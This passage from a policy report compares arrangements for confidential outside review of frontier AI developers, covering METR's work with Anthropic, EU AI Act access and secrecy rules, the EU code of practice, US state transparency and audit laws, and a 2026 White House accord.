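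Another benefit Cotra lists is that companies can learn from each other's safety work, mainly through public reports because they rarely share detailed information privately. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, which is to stop rivals from learning how to speed up research. A reviewer could in principle publish the safety information and withhold what would help rivals, but the same fact may do both. If a review revealed which research tasks a company had handed over to AI, outsiders would learn where human oversight was decreasing, and competitors would learn what to automate next. Cotra accepts that reviewers will have to work around redactions for intellectual property and won't achieve complete openness.

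### The arrangements compared

The table compares three of METR's arrangements on the five questions from the beginning. The first two cells marked "probably" are inferences from METR's usual practice and from the existence of contracts.

| | Sabotage review, 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see the information? | A small METR team, later more of its core staff | METR staff working on the assessment | Six METR employees |
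| Where? | In shared documents, a Slack channel and calls | Probably on METR's own systems | In Anthropic's offices, on its equipment |
| What may leave? | Anything that doesn't reveal Anthropic's confidential information | Non-public facts that the company concerned has approved | Anything that Anthropic doesn't redact |
| What does the public read, and who decides? | METR's review, after Anthropic has checked it for leaks | METR's report, which no company can veto | METR's conclusions, with a note of important redactions |
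| What happens after a breach? | A claim under the non-disclosure agreement | Probably a contract claim | Probably a contract claim |

The last row has the least evidence behind it. The 2025 review mentions its non-disclosure agreement but no particular penalty, and money would be a poor remedy anyway. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a non-profit, but a leading developer could easily lose more if an important training method leaked. METR's reputation is probably the better security. If one of its employees took a secret to a rival, the other developers might all refuse to work with it, and it would have little left to do. That threat works for an organisation whose whole business is evaluation, but it would be weaker for a large consulting firm with many other clients, or for an evaluator planning to join a laboratory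 the following year.

### Money, and rivals as reviewers

METR runs on donations, though it discloses that developers have given it model access and free usage. Accenture takes payment from the company it evaluates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that donations solve the problem. Bak-Coleman criticises an open letter on embedded evaluators, in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, says developers should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". The paper's objection is that many of the twelve share board members and advisers, grew with money from effective altruism charities, and employ people who used to work for the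 developers. The head of one, for instance, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

Some of this overlap is hard to avoid, because few people who haven't worked with frontier developers understand their models. Bank supervisors have the same difficulty with former bankers. But the Frontier Risk Report supports a version of the complaint that doesn't depend on donors. METR took no fee that would explain its restraint, but held back because it needed the companies to let it return. Pooled funding wouldn't change that unless developers also lost the right to refuse a review.

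OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that they later came close to an agreement to do more. Apart from a frontier model's developer, its competitors employ the people best qualified to test it. These reviewers would need no training and might be keen to find faults, but using them would break the first rule for research centres and advisers in defence, that whoever reads a supplier's data must not compete with it. Rivals can reasonably question each other's models and publish the answers, since customers can do much the same, but it is difficult to imagine either company letting the other's engineers read its training records.

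## AI laws and voluntary commitments on confidential review

METR could read Anthropic's records only because Anthropic gave it access. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to demand similar access and fine developers that refuse. American lawmakers have been more cautious. California and New York mainly require developers to publish documents about their own safety work, Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, and the federal government relies on voluntary commitments.

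### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter rules for the most capable models, which it classifies as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission enforces these rules, mainly through its AI Office.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can request source code.

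Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The same limit applies to a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Anthropic's first answer to METR about pressure on its model's chain of thought was wrong, and Anthropic corrected it without penalty. A similar mistake in an answer to the Commission could lead to a fine if it were negligent. This risk should make companies check their answers, but it may also encourage them to have lawyers write them as briefly as possible.

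The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can ask for a model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. This access can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which is close to what Anthropic voluntarily gave METR's embedded team. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

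Developers may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The regulation doesn't mention secure enclaves or caps on what reviewers may export, so a developer could presumably use them if the reviewers could still do their work.

The Commission may also require the developer to turn off any logs that would record what the reviewers do, which keeps the developer from learning the test questions. But Charnock and colleagues list such logs among the safeguards for a developer's secrets, because they show who connected and which files they opened. Without the logs, a developer would struggle to tell whether a reviewer had copied something. A neutral party could keep sealed logs and open them only after a suspected leak, but the regulation doesn't provide for this.

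The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright but didn't name the companies that received them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

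Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. There is no public sign that the Commission has yet evaluated a model under Article 92, so nobody knows how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights.

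### Secrecy duties on the EU's reviewers

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including outside experts, to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets and source code, though the public-interest exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive still apply. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, and they must protect it from hackers and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately.

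Reviewers often can't tell whether a document is necessary until they have read it, so a developer could use the necessity rule to resist open-ended requests.

A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because regulators can disclose information only where strictly necessary, while a company often needs only to assert that something is secret. The first claim misreads the article, which applies "strictly necessary" to what authorities may request. The second is less persuasive now than it was in 2025 because, in proceedings that could lead to a fine, the July 2026 regulation lets the Commission require a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document and describe each redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

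The Commission can disclose a genuine secret if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The owner has one week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission has to issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing, which gives the owner a little time to go to court.

When the Commission chooses experts, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint someone who has had such a contract. Banning them would probably exclude METR, which has agreements with several developers, and many of the people who know frontier models best. A developer can object that an expert lacks the required skill or independence, but it can't veto the choice.

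Experts must also follow the EU treaty rule on professional secrecy, which still applies after their work ends. But the regulation doesn't stop them from joining a rival laboratory once their appointment is over, or require them to report the move.

The rules are stricter for a developer's own advisers. If the Commission proposes a fine, a few named outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer can normally read the Commission's file without redactions, including documents from other companies. An adviser who takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation, or in the three years after it, must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the papers. The same rule should apply to experts who inspect a model's weights and code, because they could learn much more than these advisers.

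The regulation's only penalty for an expert who fails to protect secrets is that the expert can lose the appointment. National trade secret law would also apply, and the developer could seek compensation from the EU, whose treaties make it liable for damage caused by its institutions or staff. In 1985 the EU's Court of Justice held the Commission liable to Stanley Adams, who had secretly given it documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission had let the company see papers that revealed Adams as the source. The court halved his compensation because he had been careless too. A developer would find it harder to prove its losses from a leaked training method.

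Neither Article 92 nor the July regulation requires the Commission to publish evaluation results. Outsiders could request them under the EU's general law on access to documents, as researchers did with drug trial results. But the courts have let the Commission presume that its files in competition cases are confidential, and it would probably argue for the same presumption here.

### Evaluators under the EU code

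Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) normally requires developers to have independent outsiders test a model before its release. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it can't find anyone qualified after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. Evaluators must have security procedures, and must agree to protect commercial secrets if they need to see any. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without permission.

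The code leaves most other terms to contract. It sets a standard of "adequate" access, which may include activations, raw chains of thought and a version of the model without safety training. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels to make that standard more precise.

Evaluators who test a model after its release have a clearer right to publish. A signatory must give some of them free access to its most capable released version, the chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing if they follow certain rules, such as reporting their findings to the developer first. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The code doesn't extend these protections to evaluators who test a model before release, although they are likely to see more secrets and their findings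 could still affect whether the developer releases the model.

The AI Office gets much more information than the public does. Each signatory sends the office an unredacted copy of its safety framework, the company's general plan for managing risks. Before releasing a model, the signatory also sends a report that outlines the training method and data and gives all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test. The report must also describe, at a high level, the techniques the developer intends to use to improve the model over the next six months, which would be of great interest to competitors.

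The code calls for public summaries of both documents only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office has the full versions and could check whether a summary is misleading, much as METR compared the two versions of Anthropic's risk report, but the code doesn't require it to. A separate chapter on technical documentation recommends publishing that documentation but doesn't require it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

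### Redactions in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they redacted and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

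Unlike Florida's hurricane commissioners, California officials have no routine right to read that full text. The attorney general could demand it during an investigation, but would need some reason to start one.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. On redactions, the law relies far more on trust than on verification. Of the people who worked on the paper, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under the law. The companies and the officials who oversee them evidently recruit from the same small group.

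Under California's SB 53, the largest developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's public-records law doesn't cover these summaries, but the office can pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets. SB 53 doesn't require outside review, and it doesn't impose a duty of secrecy on reviewers a developer chooses to hire.

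New York's legislature took a different approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety plans, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could still see the plans on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with wording closer to California's, so officials may well have lost this right. The original rule was better because an official with a duty of secrecy can read the redacted text without helping the developer's rivals, and can tell whether it contains a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

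### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no exception for trade secrets. Since January 2026, it has required developers to post a summary of their training data, including where the datasets came from, roughly how much data they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, and how the developer processed them. A developer can protect its methods only by keeping the summary general.

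xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation and forces it to speak. If it wins its appeal against the March 2026 ruling, states will probably add redaction clauses like SB 53's to their other transparency laws. A win for California would settle much less about confidential review, because AB 2013 requires disclosure to the public and never promised secrecy, the kind of promise on which *Monsanto* turned.

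### Audits in three states

Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws on outside audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition helped with the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills, so its account is favorable to the laws.

- Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and has rules on access to the results, how long to keep them, and publication.
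- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards for AI auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 told a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a bill, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027.

Only Illinois makes anyone undergo an audit. A yearly audit suits a company's procedures better than its models, which can change within weeks.

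The coalition doesn't describe a statutory duty of secrecy for auditors in any of the three states, or a penalty for leaks. California's register could still deter leaks if the state removed auditors who broke a confidence, because they could no longer work there. The working groups' standards could make secrecy a condition of staying on the register.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord on what it calls "super intelligence", signed by SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

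The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a list of deadlines. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, gives them as follows:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

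The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but none for the audits, and the hiring deadline falls a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. Florida, by contrast, gives hurricane modellers a year to meet its standards after it adopts them. Anthropic may have already met the hiring deadline, since it chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September.

The commitments on the White House list don't cover what an auditor may see, must keep secret or may publish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review.

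The federal government also reviews some models itself. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government spend up to a month vetting the most advanced systems for national security risks before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The administration finished the detailed rules on 1 August but showed them only to selected companies, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations asked the president to publish the rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

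The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but not its rules on who may handle a developer's model and what happens to the model after testing. Publishing those rules would reveal nothing about any particular model and would let smaller developers assess the terms before accepting them. Federal officials who leaked a developer's secrets could face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act regardless of what is in the unpublished rules.

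### Contracts or fixed rules

Leaving the terms to contract has some advantages. A two-week test of a model's answers needs much lighter rules than a months-long review of training records by a team. Terms have also been improving quickly. In 2025, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but in 2026 no company could veto its Frontier Risk Report. A law passed in 2025 might have made the earlier terms the norm.

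But METR had unusual bargaining power, because it is well known and doesn't depend on developers' fees. An auditor competing for a contract before 31 December has much less, and a developer can choose whichever firm asks for the least. These contracts are usually private, so readers of a favourable report can't tell whether the auditor was free to write an unfavourable one. A contract also can't make a leak a crime, or stop a court from ordering the auditor to hand over documents in someone else's lawsuit.

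Desai favours minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and independent checks on their work. As the article discloses, Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The company would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, which is a reason to be careful about Desai's proposals, but the gaps Desai identifies are real.

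Lawmakers could combine approaches by imposing a penalty for leaks and a limit on publication delays, which an individual auditor would find hard to obtain, and letting the developer and auditor negotiate the rest.

The table compares the main instruments on the five questions. A blank cell means that none of the provisions described above answers the question.

| Instrument | Who may see the information? | Where? | What may leave? | What does the public read, and who decides? | What happens after a breach? |
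|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and July 2026 regulation | Commission staff and the experts it appoints | Wherever the Commission's request specifies | Only data that is strictly necessary, which authorities must later delete | | The expert can lose the appointment, and the EU may owe compensation |
| EU code, before release | Qualified evaluators who agree to protect secrets, and the AI Office | | | Summaries, from which the developer can remove commercial details | |
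| EU code, after release | Evaluators chosen under published criteria | Through an interface, on the developer's premises or hardware, or by download | Findings, normally after at most 30 business days | Whatever the evaluators publish | The evaluator can lose the protection against retaliation |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, for summaries of risks from internal use | | | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions that the developer chooses and explains | |
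| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | | | Audit results, as the Act requires | |
| White House accord | An external auditor that the company hires | | | | |
| Federal vetting before release | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | | | | Officials can face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act |
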